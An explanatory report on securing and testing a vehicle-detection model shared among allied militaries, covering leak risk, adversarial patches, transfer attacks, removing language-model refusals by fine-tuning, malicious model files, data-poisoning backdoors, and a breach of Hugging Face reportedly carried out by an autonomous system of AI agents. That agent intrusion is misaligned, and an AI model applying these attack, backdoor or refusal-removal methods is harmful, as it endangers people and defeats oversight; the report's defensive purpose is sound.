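Jack Teixeira's leak of US intelligence documents shows how much one junior person can expose. His main job in an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard was to maintain and troubleshoot other people's classified workstations. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he received a top-secret clearance for this work in 2021 and ran hundreds of searches unrelated to it. From about January 2022, he posted classified information on Discord, a chat platform. By the time he was arrested in April 2023, the documents had spread to other sites. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) reports that they eventually reached pro-Russian military bloggers.

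Much of the damage fell on other countries. The Irish Times' *Pentagon leaks* (2023) reported, while the documents were still unverified, that they described Ukraine's lack of ammunition and claimed that Washington had spied on South Korea and Israel. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Pentagon leak sour US relationship with its allies?*, they also appeared to show that South Korean security officials were worried that artillery shells they provided to the United States could go on to Ukraine, which could breach South Korea's own policy on lethal aid. None of these governments employed Teixeira or was in a position to notice his searches.

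The people who could notice what Teixeira was doing did too little. His superiors warned him twice. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that some supervisors told him to shred his notes but did not alert the proper authorities. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) explains that the Inspector General named Teixeira as the primary cause of the leaks and also blamed unit members who deliberately failed to report their concerns.

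Teixeira leaked documents, not models, so we can't use his case to estimate how often models are stolen. But it does help decide who should own the insider risk. The owner has to be in C, because only C's officers can see that a technician in C's forces is behaving oddly. But A and B can insist that the repository log every download and show contributors the log for their own models. They can also insist that the technician who repairs C's workstations has no permission to download B's detector. A dishonest technician would need to copy only one file once, whereas Teixeira removed material repeatedly over many months.

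### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that each holder of a model has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. The figure is only an illustration, since no public record of such losses exists. If the holders' losses are independent, meaning that a loss by one makes a loss by another neither more nor less likely, the chance that at least one of *n* holders loses the model is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

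If each holder independently has a 2% chance of a loss each year, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% for three holders and 48% for 32. Over five years, the chance for three holders rises to 26%.

The risk also differs between holders. If two of the three have a 1% chance and the third has a 10% chance, the combined chance is 11.8%, and most of it comes from the third. A would then benefit more from helping that country with its security than from further improving A's own.

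#### When the holders share software

The formula fails if one event can hit several holders at once, which shared software makes possible. According to MITRE, in the last week of December 2022 an attacker compromised a package required by test versions of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Otherwise unconnected organisations could have installed the compromised package that week.

Suppose that 32 countries use the same program to store their models. Each still has about a 2% chance of a loss, but half of that now comes from a flaw in the shared program that would expose all 32 copies at once. The chance of at least one loss falls from 48% to 28%, because losses that would have happened separately now happen together. The chance that all 32 countries lose the model in the same year rises from practically zero to about 1%.

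For secrecy, the merged risk is smaller if each country's 2% stays the same, because an enemy who wants the weights needs only one copy. But the 2% may rise, because a flaw that gives access to 32 armed forces is worth far more effort to an attacker than a flaw that gives access to one. For integrity and availability, the merged risk is much worse, because if the shared program corrupts the detector, every country loses it at once and none can lend another a clean copy.

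Different contributors' models can also be built from the same base model. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that building military systems on commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, gives enemies more ways to attack those systems. They point out that these base models are publicly available, so an enemy can probe one without stealing anything. Their argument concerns models much larger than a vehicle detector, and they give no measured rate of attack. But if A and another contributor start from the same public base model, an assessor should not count their detectors as independent.

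### How a leak makes deception easier

With only black-box access, an enemy has to test each disguise in front of C's drones, which is slow and risks losing a vehicle. If an intelligence service steals B's file, the enemy gains white-box access and can try thousands of disguises on a computer. According to MITRE's ATLAS, an attacker who obtains parts of the deployed model can craft deceptive inputs against it directly, while other material helps the attacker build a stand-in.

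An assessor who scores leakage and deception separately will miss this. Suppose that the enemy has a 5% chance in a year of finding a disguise that works reliably if it can only watch, and a 50% chance if it has the weights from the start of the year. Both figures are again illustrations. With three holders, the chance of successful deception is

(0.059 × 0.50) + (0.941 × 0.05) = 0.077, or 7.7%.

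With 32 holders it is 26%, even with the same detector and the same enemy skill. Each new member of the repository therefore adds to the risk of deception for all the others, so A should recalculate that row whenever someone joins.

Other risks are linked in the same way. According to MITRE, a stolen account may have permission to change models as well as read them, so a stolen password could lead to tampering. Anyone who has the weights can also search them for traces of B's training images.

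### The register for the vehicle detector

In this register, a low likelihood is below 1% a year, medium is 1% to 10%, and high is above 10%. A consequence is low if routine maintenance can fix it, medium if the partners know about the damage and can work around it, and high if drones may fail without anyone knowing or if all three countries have to stop using the detector. The entries are judgements made for this example.

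| Asset | Attacker | Access | Effect | Likelihood | Consequence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on C's drones | Enemy who recovers a drone | White-box | Enemy studies the detector; C knows a drone is missing | High | Medium, for A, B and C | C's drone commander |
| Weights on B's server | Hostile intelligence service | White-box after theft | Enemy prepares disguises while C flies on unaware | Medium | High, for A, B and C | B's head of network security |
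| Weights in C's offices | Insider in C's forces | White-box by permitted download | Weights reach an enemy or the public | Medium | High, for A, B and C | C's security officer |
| Software that loads the model | Compromised supplier | Control of the code | All three run altered software at once | Low | High, for A, B and C | Repository operator |
| A's conditions of use | C, if its interests diverge | White-box, lawful | C misuses the detector or passes it on | Low | Medium, for A | A's export authority |
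| Detections in flight | Enemy on the ground | Black-box | Disguised vehicles go unseen | Medium; high after a leak | High, for C | C's drone commander |
| B's training images | Anyone with the weights | White-box | Details of the images come out | Low | Medium, for B | B's data manager |
| A's labels | None | None | Every version mislabels one truck | Medium | Medium, for A, B and C | A's development team |

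Capture is more likely than theft from B's server, but theft would do more harm because C would have no reason to change its tactics. A has also prepared for capture by releasing only a version whose loss it could accept. B should likewise add only snow and forest images whose loss it could accept.

### Whether the scores give false precision

Critics reasonably object that risk registers present guesses as measurements. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) argue in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* that a useful measure must be reliable, which means, among other things, that its value does not depend on who takes it. If A's assessor rates theft from B's server at 2 out of 5 and B's own assessor rates it at 1, the score is unreliable.

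The common practice of multiplying a likelihood score by a consequence score makes the ranking worse, because it can put a smaller risk above a larger one. On scales where each step is a tenfold increase, likelihood might run from 1 (0.01% a year) to 5 (near certainty), and consequence might start at 1 (€10,000), which makes 3 equal to €1 million. A near-certain loss of €10,000 then scores 5 × 1 = 5 and costs about €10,000 a year on average. A 0.1% chance a year of losing €1 million scores 2 × 3 = 6 but costs only €1,000 a year on average.

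Using ranges deals with part of the problem. If each holder's yearly chance of a loss is between 0.5% and 5%, the chance of at least one loss that year is between 1.5% and 14% for three holders, and between 15% and 81% for 32. These ranges are wide but do not overlap, so A can conclude that sharing with 32 countries is riskier than sharing with three, even if it is wrong about the rate by a factor of ten.

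Ranking the risks takes even less information. The assessors can compare two rows at a time and decide which risk they would remove first, without putting a number on either. If A and B disagree about a pair, the disagreement is worth investigating. But a ranking does not show whether even the top risk is small enough to accept, so the partners still need at least a rough estimate for the rows that could stop the project.

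Evidence from attacks on real systems can narrow the estimates if the conditions match. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that researchers often give the attacker more access than is usual in practice. Laboratory success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a typical company. But several countries receive complete weights from a shared repository, so the white-box attacker assumed in laboratory studies is realistic there.

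The partners can also hire a red team, a group that attacks a system in order to test it. If the team tries 20 times to steal the file from B's server and fails every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence and assuming that the attempts are independent and resemble a real enemy's. The test also doesn't measure how often an enemy will try. Vassilev and colleagues value such testing because it can make an attack take more effort than many attackers are willing to make, but they advise organisations with high stakes to consider other safeguards as well. The register should therefore give the date and basis of each likelihood, such as "estimate by two officers" or "20 failed attempts in March", so that C can tell which entries rest on a test.

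## Testing how an enemy could deceive or reuse a shared model

A, B and C can replace some of the guesses in their risk register with measurements by attacking the detector themselves. Most of the tests use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. The tests start with white-box attacks because A assumes that the enemy will recover a drone with the weights on board.

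### How gradients guide a white-box attack

Training relies on a calculation called the gradient. For every weight, the computer works out how much the model's error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and apply the same calculation to an image. The attacker works out how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then brightens or darkens each pixel, whichever raises the error.

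To keep the image looking normal, the attacker sets a limit on the change. Let *x* be the image, *y* the right answer, *L* the model's error and *δ* the change to the image. The attacker then looks for the *δ* that makes

L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where *ε* is the most that any one pixel may change. A quick approximate solution moves every pixel by the full *ε*, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

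δᵢ = ε × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)

A very simple detector shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose that it looks at an image of 100 by 100 pixels, multiplies the brightness of each pixel (from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the results and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03, or about 8 of the usual 256 levels of brightness. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

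10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

A vehicle that scored 2 now scores −1, and the detector misses it. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, random changes of 0.03 typically move the score by about 0.03, a hundredth of the attacker's change. A detector that works well on grainy images can therefore still fail against an attacker.

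A's detector is not linear, so its gradient changes as the image changes. The attacker therefore takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and staying within the limit. This requires little equipment. The attacks in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) ran on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card.

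### From altered pixels to printed patches

C's enemy has to change the scene because it cannot edit the pixels inside a drone's camera. The most studied method is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed on or beside the vehicle. A patch covers only part of the image but can use any colours the printer can produce. The attacker optimises the pattern over many images, with random changes of size, angle and brightness, so that one print works from many viewpoints.

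Woo and Lee first pasted their patches into existing images of a side street, taken from a height of about 40 metres. Their target was YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had fine-tuned to find cars from above. They scored it by mean average precision, which rewards finding vehicles and penalises false alarms. An optimised patch on each roof cut the score from 56%, the result without patches, to 6%. A patch with a random pattern cut it to 20%, so 36 of the 50 lost points could have come from covering the roof with any busy pattern. With strips on the ground on both sides of the car, the random pattern accounted for only 17 of 45 lost points.

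#### Field tests and their conditions

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that patches can work outdoors. The team had the weights of a YOLOv3 car detector and optimised their patches on images of the same street and car park they later used for testing. One design was an A0-sized patch for the car's roof, and the other was three 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car. The team filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, at 40 metres, and from a drone at 60 metres.

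The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the patch. (The paper's text gives 85% as the upper figure, but the lowest ratio it lists corresponds to 80%.) Lower confidence doesn't always hide a car. In one example the score fell from 0.914 to 0.288, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car, but one with a threshold of 0.25 would still find it. The field test also included no random patches for comparison. In the paper's digital tests, random roof patches had cut confidence by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, so the optimised pattern probably caused only part of the outdoor drop. Woo and Lee's table of field results reprints this experiment's data, so an assessor should count the two papers as one field test.

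Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They used a drone to film a moving Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attacked four versions of another common detector, Faster R-CNN, with patches optimised on existing image sets rather than on images of the site. They described the printed patches as "entirely ineffective". Glare, dust and trees interfered with the patches, but also made the Jeep harder to detect without a patch. The study used only one target vehicle, and the researchers judged some results by eye. None of the detectors was optimised for the test conditions, although one had been trained on drone images of a different vehicle in the Californian desert.

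Much of the disagreement is probably because Du and colleagues knew the place in advance and filmed from half the height or less. An enemy defending its own ground will also know the place, so that advantage is realistic. Whether the lower height is realistic depends on how high C flies.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how well a patch hid vehicles from a camera at different heights in a simulated city. The patch was two metres wide but covered only about 36 pixels at the resolution they designed it for, so the camera blurred away any finer detail. They had the weights of the target model, a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes around objects. With the camera almost directly overhead, the patch hid 69% of the vehicles the model had found without it when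 the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

Detectors were much harder to fool. A patch optimised using the weights of a detector called RetinaNet hid 5% of vehicles, while an ordinary decal of the same size hid 3%. Shrestha and colleagues then printed the patch, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match real flights. The patch failed in all 21 photographs within the simulated range of heights. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3% at 95% confidence, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted by the simulation. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

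Their work also explains why published pictures of patch attacks often look more alarming than the attacks' success rates. When they fitted a separate patch to each of 24 images, the segmentation model missed the vehicle every time. A single printable patch for all vehicles and heights succeeded in 42% of the same images. A real enemy needs this general patch because it must print the patch before C's drone arrives.

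The risk register used an illustrative 50% chance that an enemy with the weights would find a reliable disguise in a year. That estimate seems plausible for drones that fly low over a site the enemy has prepared, but too high for drones that stay at 120 metres.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights cannot calculate the gradient but can still find a deceptive image by trial and error. The attacker sends the model an image, makes a small change, sends it again and keeps the change if the model's confidence in the right answer falls. *STROKE* (2026) reports such an attack, which places simple marks over about 2% of an image, with a limit of 10,000 queries. It changed the model's answer for 99% of the images. The success rate fell to 46% when the researchers photographed the altered images from 20 centimetres, whereas a drone might photograph them from 60 metres, which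 is 300 times as far away.

The number of queries matters more to C than the success rate. An attacker who can send ten images a second to a server can make 10,000 queries in 17 minutes. An enemy on the ground who learns a handful of answers from each flight would need thousands of flights to get as many. B should therefore limit and log C's queries when it lets C try the new version on recorded footage.

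That enemy will do better with a transfer attack, which takes an adversarial example built on one model and uses it against another. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of its weights, and hopes the result also fools the target.

In the classic demonstration, from 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues deceived a model without knowing its weights or architecture. The company MetaMind had trained the model to read handwritten digits and ran it on its own servers. The researchers sent it about 6,400 images, trained a substitute on its answers and built adversarial examples on the substitute. MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of them.

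Attacks transfer because models trained for the same job tend to rely on similar features of the image. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites studies that found similar adversarial changes across related architectures. More recent models remain vulnerable. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested seven methods on models that classify medical images. Attacks built on one substitute model fooled other models 80.5% to 81.4% of the time, and an attack built on several substitutes did so 92.3% of the time. Success also varied with the target. Attacks fooled ResNet50, an older convolutional network, in 72% to 73.5% of attempts, while attacks between vision transformers, a newer family of architectures, succeeded 91% to 93% of the time.

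These attackers could edit the image file directly, which C's enemy cannot do. Printed patterns on vehicles transfer much less reliably. Shrestha and colleagues tested their patch on three detectors whose weights they had not used, and it hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than the ordinary decal. But the patch hid 77% of vehicles from one segmentation model whose weights they had also not used, compared with 17% for the ordinary decal. It hid only 13% from the model they had designed it for.

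Even a shared name is a poor guide to whether an attack on one model will work on another. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches that hid people from the detector YOLOv2 did not transfer well to its successor, YOLOv3. The partners therefore have to measure how well attacks transfer between each pair of models they use.

### When allies share a weakness

Suppose that a disguise evades a detector 30% of the time. If A, B and C point three different detectors at the same vehicle, and the detectors fail independently, the disguise evades all three

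0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7% of the time

If a disguise evades one detector 30% of the time, and all three partners run that detector on equivalent views, it evades all three 30% of the time. Real systems fall between this case and fully independent failures, because a disguise that fools one detector is more likely to fool another. Let *t* be the chance that a disguise that has fooled the first detector also fools a given one of the other two. If those two then fail independently of each other, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × t², which is 10.8% when *t* is 60% and 19.2% when *t* is 80%.

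When partners use different detectors, one may catch a disguised vehicle that another misses, but this helps only if they watch the same ground and share what they find. The average number of misses stays the same, since each partner still misses 30% of the disguised vehicles. Different detectors also make the enemy's preparation harder, because one disguise no longer works against the whole coalition.

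In the running example, *t* is probably high, because A's private version, A's release version and B's version share an architecture, a task and much of their training data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, distinguishes transfer across each of these three. But *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) points out that attacks may not carry over well to every locally fine-tuned version of a central model. B's snow and forest images may have changed the detector enough that some disguises no longer work. A can find out by building patches on the release version, the one an enemy is most likely to capture, and testing them on the other two.

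Musser and colleagues add that a fix to one model may not protect the models derived from it. If A retrains its detector to resist a particular patch, B's and C's copies stay vulnerable until B repeats its fine-tuning on the new version and C installs the result.

### What an enemy could do with the detector itself

An enemy who obtains the file can also use it, most simply by running the detector on video from the enemy's own drones. Nothing in the weights restricts who can run it. The detector will find whatever A and B trained it to find, including any type of vehicle that both sides operate.

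The enemy can also fine-tune the detector to recognise C's vehicles. This takes fewer labelled images than training one from scratch, though the enemy could also start from a public detector. Before release, A can estimate how much more the shared detector would help by fine-tuning the release version and a good public model on the same 500 images of C's vehicles, then comparing how many vehicles each one misses. If the two do about equally well, a leak would add little to the enemy's targeting.

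Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models already carry this risk, because adversaries could use them for surveillance and targeting. They also doubt that restricting the release of weights helps much, since an attacker can copy a model's behaviour through queries alone. They do not measure how much an adversary would gain. The point about copying is strongest for models that anyone can query. Outsiders cannot query C's drones, so keeping the weights secret still protects A.

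The third use is rehearsal, which may be the most valuable for most armies. The enemy parks its own tanks in a field, films them from the height at which C usually flies and runs the detector on the footage. It then tries nets, branches, mud and different parking places, and keeps what works. This takes no gradients or special printing. Updating the detector may undo some of the enemy's work, but C would first have to know about the leak.

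#### Safeguards in language models

If the repository also holds language models, their built-in safeguards may not prevent misuse by an enemy who obtains the weights. Developers train many of these models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check the questions and answers. The filters usually run on the supplier's server, so they offer no protection once someone runs the weights elsewhere. Researchers have also repeatedly weakened or removed refusals in models with public weights by training them further, using very little data and computing power compared with the original training.

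Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals, so B could damage a safeguard by accident. A should have the refusals retested each time a partner fine-tunes the model. It should also assume that a determined holder of the weights can remove the refusals, and base its release decision on what the model could do without them.

### Defences and their cost in accuracy

The most direct defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts the weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. If each attack takes ten small steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computing. The larger drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. In an influential 2017 experiment, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a model to sort small photographs into ten classes, with an attacker who could change each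 pixel by up to 8 levels of brightness. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered it on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%.

The defended model therefore made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images and still failed on most of the attacked ones. The figures for a vehicle detector will differ, but Musser and colleagues also warn that retraining a model for security may make it perform worse on normal inputs. C will meet far more ordinary vehicles than adversarial ones, so it could lose more from the defence than from the attacks.

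Sharing a hardened model adds another risk. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained models make better substitutes for transfer attacks than ordinary ones, both within a family of architectures and across families. The effect was greatest when the target had also gone through adversarial training. If A hardens its detector and an enemy captures it, the enemy may be able to attack the other partners' detectors more effectively than it could have with the original. A should test for this before it offers a hardened version.

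A certified bound is stronger, because it is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. In the simple detector above, the attacker can move the score by at most 3, so a vehicle that scores 5 will still score at least 2 and the detector is certain to find it. A vehicle that scores 2 has no such guarantee.

The proof is much harder for a deep network. One common method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's majority answer. The noise hides fine detail, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Using a thousand copies of each frame at 30 frames a second would also require 30,000 detector runs a second, too many for a drone's computer. The certificate covers only the changes in its definition, so a limit of 0.03 per pixel gives no protection against a poster that turns a white roof black. Shrestha and colleagues mention certified defences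 designed for patches but did not test any.

C could instead combine different models and sensors. A pattern printed in coloured ink need not hide the heat of an engine from a thermal camera. Suppose that a disguise evades the ordinary camera 30% of the time and the thermal camera 20% of the time, independently. The result depends on how C combines them:

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Disguised vehicles missed | False alarms on empty frames |
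|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera alone | 30% | 2% |
| Either camera finds it | 6% | 4% |
| Both cameras must find it | 44% | 0.04% |

The false alarm figures assume that each camera raises a false alarm on 2% of empty frames, also independently of the other. The "either" rule is by far the best against disguises, but it gives C's operators twice as many false alarms to check and requires a second camera on each drone.

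C's drones also see each vehicle in many frames. Woo and Lee suggest checking for detections that flicker or vanish from one frame to the next, since a patch may not work equally well in every frame. They did not test this, but it requires only some computing and could be worth trying first.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the US Air Force. Their report, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), says the Air Force will have to depend on cyber defences that keep attackers from accessing its data or querying its models. That is harder when several countries hold the weights, so a shared detector has to withstand more attacks by itself.

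### What GARD and SABER have reported

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on these problems. The earlier one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences and ways to evaluate them. Its most useful product for A, B and C is a set of open-source tools. Miller (2022), in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, reported that developers could use them to learn defensive techniques and test their products against simulated attacks. One of the tools is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. If all three partners use the same tools with the same settings, they can compare their results.

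The later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test attacks under more realistic conditions. DARPA acknowledges that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, and that the results may not hold in real operations. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, the plan is to spend four months on preparation, then nine months on a stage with four exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

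SABER's scope fits a vehicle detector well. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, and excludes language models. The programme also covers attacks on the software around a model, which an enemy might find easier than designing an adversarial patch.

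The public record on SABER consists mainly of plans and contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million to develop attack techniques and assessment tools, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May 2026, Kitware, an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop software and take part in field tests of ground and air systems (Kitware, 2026). Neither announcement gives attack success rates. Kitware's contract runs until 2028, so the partners will need their own results before then.

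### Whether camouflage and decoys are cheaper

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to hide objects. They concluded that many were infeasible in operations, because the attacker needs to know too much and has no practical way to deliver the attack. They add that proven techniques that involve no adversarial design can be cheaper. In the desert experiment, Hartnett and colleagues likewise argued that a patch would be most interesting if it worked better than existing camouflage and decoys.

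This is a good reason not to spend the whole test budget on patches. It also fits the digital tests, in which random patterns on the roof produced much of the effect. A human watching the video will also notice a bright poster on a tank's roof, which is a further drawback for the enemy.

But a shared repository weakens part of the objection, because an enemy who recovers the model file from a crashed drone has much of the knowledge they need. Printing the pattern is also inexpensive, since Du and colleagues used coated paper. Delivery is still a problem because the pattern has to work despite dirt, weather and distance.

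An enemy with the weights can also use the rehearsals described above to improve ordinary camouflage, by checking which nets work against the detector. It can check whether a plywood tank registers as a tank before it builds fifty of them. The partners should therefore test nets and decoys first, letting the testers use the weights to improve them, and then see whether optimised patches add anything.

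### What a test report should contain

A test report should let C decide whether the results apply to its own drones. For the vehicle detector, it should include:

- The exact version of the model, whether it was the full or the compressed file, and the confidence score above which it reported a vehicle.
- Missed vehicles and false alarms on ordinary images, for each type of vehicle and terrain, before and after any defence.
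- What the testers had to work with: the weights or only queries, how many queries, how much time, and whether they knew the site.
- Height, camera angle, light and weather, and whether the vehicles were real, model or simulated.
- Results for each disguise next to results for a plain or random object of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues found that such an object accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors.
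- The number of separate vehicles as well as the number of images. Their simulation used 2,534 test images but only three vehicles, and a thousand views of one truck say little about other trucks.
- Transfer between A's private version, the release version, B's version and C's own alternative.
- How the testers checked that their attack was competent.

The last item is easy to neglect, because a failed attack makes a model look robust. One of Shrestha and colleagues' attacks succeeded against only 0.5% of vehicles, even though they had the model's weights. After they found and fixed a fault in their optimisation, the attack succeeded against 5.9% of vehicles on the same model. A's testers should try several methods, run some of them for far longer than seems necessary, and confirm that each one works on a model with known weaknesses.

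If every attempt fails, the report should state how high the true success rate could still be. To show with 95% confidence that a disguise works less than 5% of the time, the testers need 59 independent trials, and the disguise must fail in all of them. Few field tests are that large, so the partners may have to pool their results.

The finished report is also useful to an enemy, since it lists what the detector misses. A can share the rates and conditions with all partners and keep the successful patterns and camouflage designs in a restricted annex. B needs that annex when it fine-tunes a new version, because the old results do not apply to the new weights and B has to run the same attacks again.

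## Checking contributed models for tampering

The tests so far assume that A and B trained the detector honestly and that nobody has altered it since. Someone has to check both assumptions before C installs B's version. Anyone with write access to the repository's storage could have altered the model on its way to C, as could the suppliers and insiders considered for the risk register.

### The admission check

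Suppose that B submits its fine-tuned detector to the repository. The operator copies the file to an isolated computer and takes seven steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Origin and signature. The operator checks B's signature on the file and A's signature on the version B started from. It also asks B which companies labelled its images and supplied its software, a practice that Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, calls "Know Your Supplier".
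2. File format. The operator rejects any file that could run code when someone loads it.
3. Training record. B lists the source of its images, who labelled them, the training code and settings, and the random seed, which is the number that determines the program's random choices.
4. Behavioural tests. The operator measures missed vehicles and false alarms on images B has never seen, then adds various markings to the vehicles and measures again.
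5. Backdoor scan. The operator runs software that looks for behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
6. Quarantine. For a few weeks, C runs the new detector beside its present one on the same video, without acting on the new one's output. Analysts examine the vehicles that only one of them found.
7. Approval. A named officer approves this exact file for a stated use. If anyone later changes the weights, even by compressing them, the new file goes back to the first step.

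Sherman finds that established security practices, such as access controls and encryption, cover many risks to AI data but do not adequately cover poisoned training data or backdoors. The operator can therefore be much more confident in the first two steps than in the scan.

### Files that run code

Many model files use pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can add a call that copies passwords or installs a program. That call runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model has processed any images.

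A weights-only format such as safetensors removes this risk. The file has a short header with the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading program copies the weights into memory and executes nothing from the file. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but the program is short enough to inspect closely.

The operator also needs code for the architecture, which a weights-only file does not contain. If B sends that code as a Python program, running it brings back the danger. For a common public architecture, the operator can use its own trusted copy. The ONNX format, which Addad and colleagues recommend, stores the weights and describes the calculation using standard operations. The operator should refuse ONNX files that need custom operations, because those require extra software.

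A safe file format such as safetensors does not protect against backdoors, because a backdoor in the detector is a pattern in its 50 million weights and the format stores those weights unchanged.

### What the Hugging Face breach exposed

Uploaded datasets can be as dangerous as uploaded models. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two flaws in the software that processed datasets. One allowed a dataset to supply its own loading code, and the other allowed text in a configuration file to run as code. The intruder took over a processing machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

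The intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI (2026) later linked the incident to its own models, which it had been evaluating.

The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. When it published these findings, it was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later said in a timeline that the only customer content the intruder accessed was solutions to cybersecurity test challenges, in five datasets.

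The breach is therefore evidence that an upload can compromise a central store, but not that anyone altered the models in it. A military repository should apply the format check to datasets too, and should assume that an intruder with the right credentials could replace a model after approval. C can detect a replacement by checking B's signature again after each download, if B keeps its signing key outside the repository.

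While responding to the breach, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. A repository operator should have such a model ready before a breach happens.

### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

Data poisoning means altering the training data so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. Suppose an enemy agent works for the company that labels A's 6,000 images. The agent picks 60 images of trucks, digitally paints a yellow chevron on each truck's roof and deletes the box that marks the truck.

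During training, the detector's error rises whenever it reports a truck with a chevron, because the label shows no truck there. On the other 5,940 images, the error rises when the detector misses a vehicle. Training lowers both errors by adjusting the weights so that the detector finds vehicles in general but not those with a yellow chevron. The enemy can then hide its own trucks from the detector by painting chevrons on them.

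Here the attacker chooses the marking first and then trains the weakness into the model, so the marking can be large and simple enough to show up clearly from the height C flies at. An adversarial patch, by contrast, has to exploit a weakness the model already has.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor because the test images contain no yellow chevrons. Even if one vehicle in 1,000 had a chevron, missing that vehicle would lower the detection rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If the same agent also labels the test images, the miss could be scored as correct.

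A tester who doesn't know the trigger can still try likely ones. Twenty shapes, ten colours and five positions give 1,000 possible markings. Testing each on 200 images takes 200,000 detector runs, or just under two hours at 30 runs a second. The tester then looks for a marking that hides far more vehicles than others of the same size. But if the trigger is a pair of markings, there are almost 500,000 pairs to try, and the same test takes more than 38 days. Faster computers would shorten the search, but the attacker could lengthen it again by adding a third marking.

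### How few poisoned examples may be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large dataset dilutes a few bad examples, using language models rather than image models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

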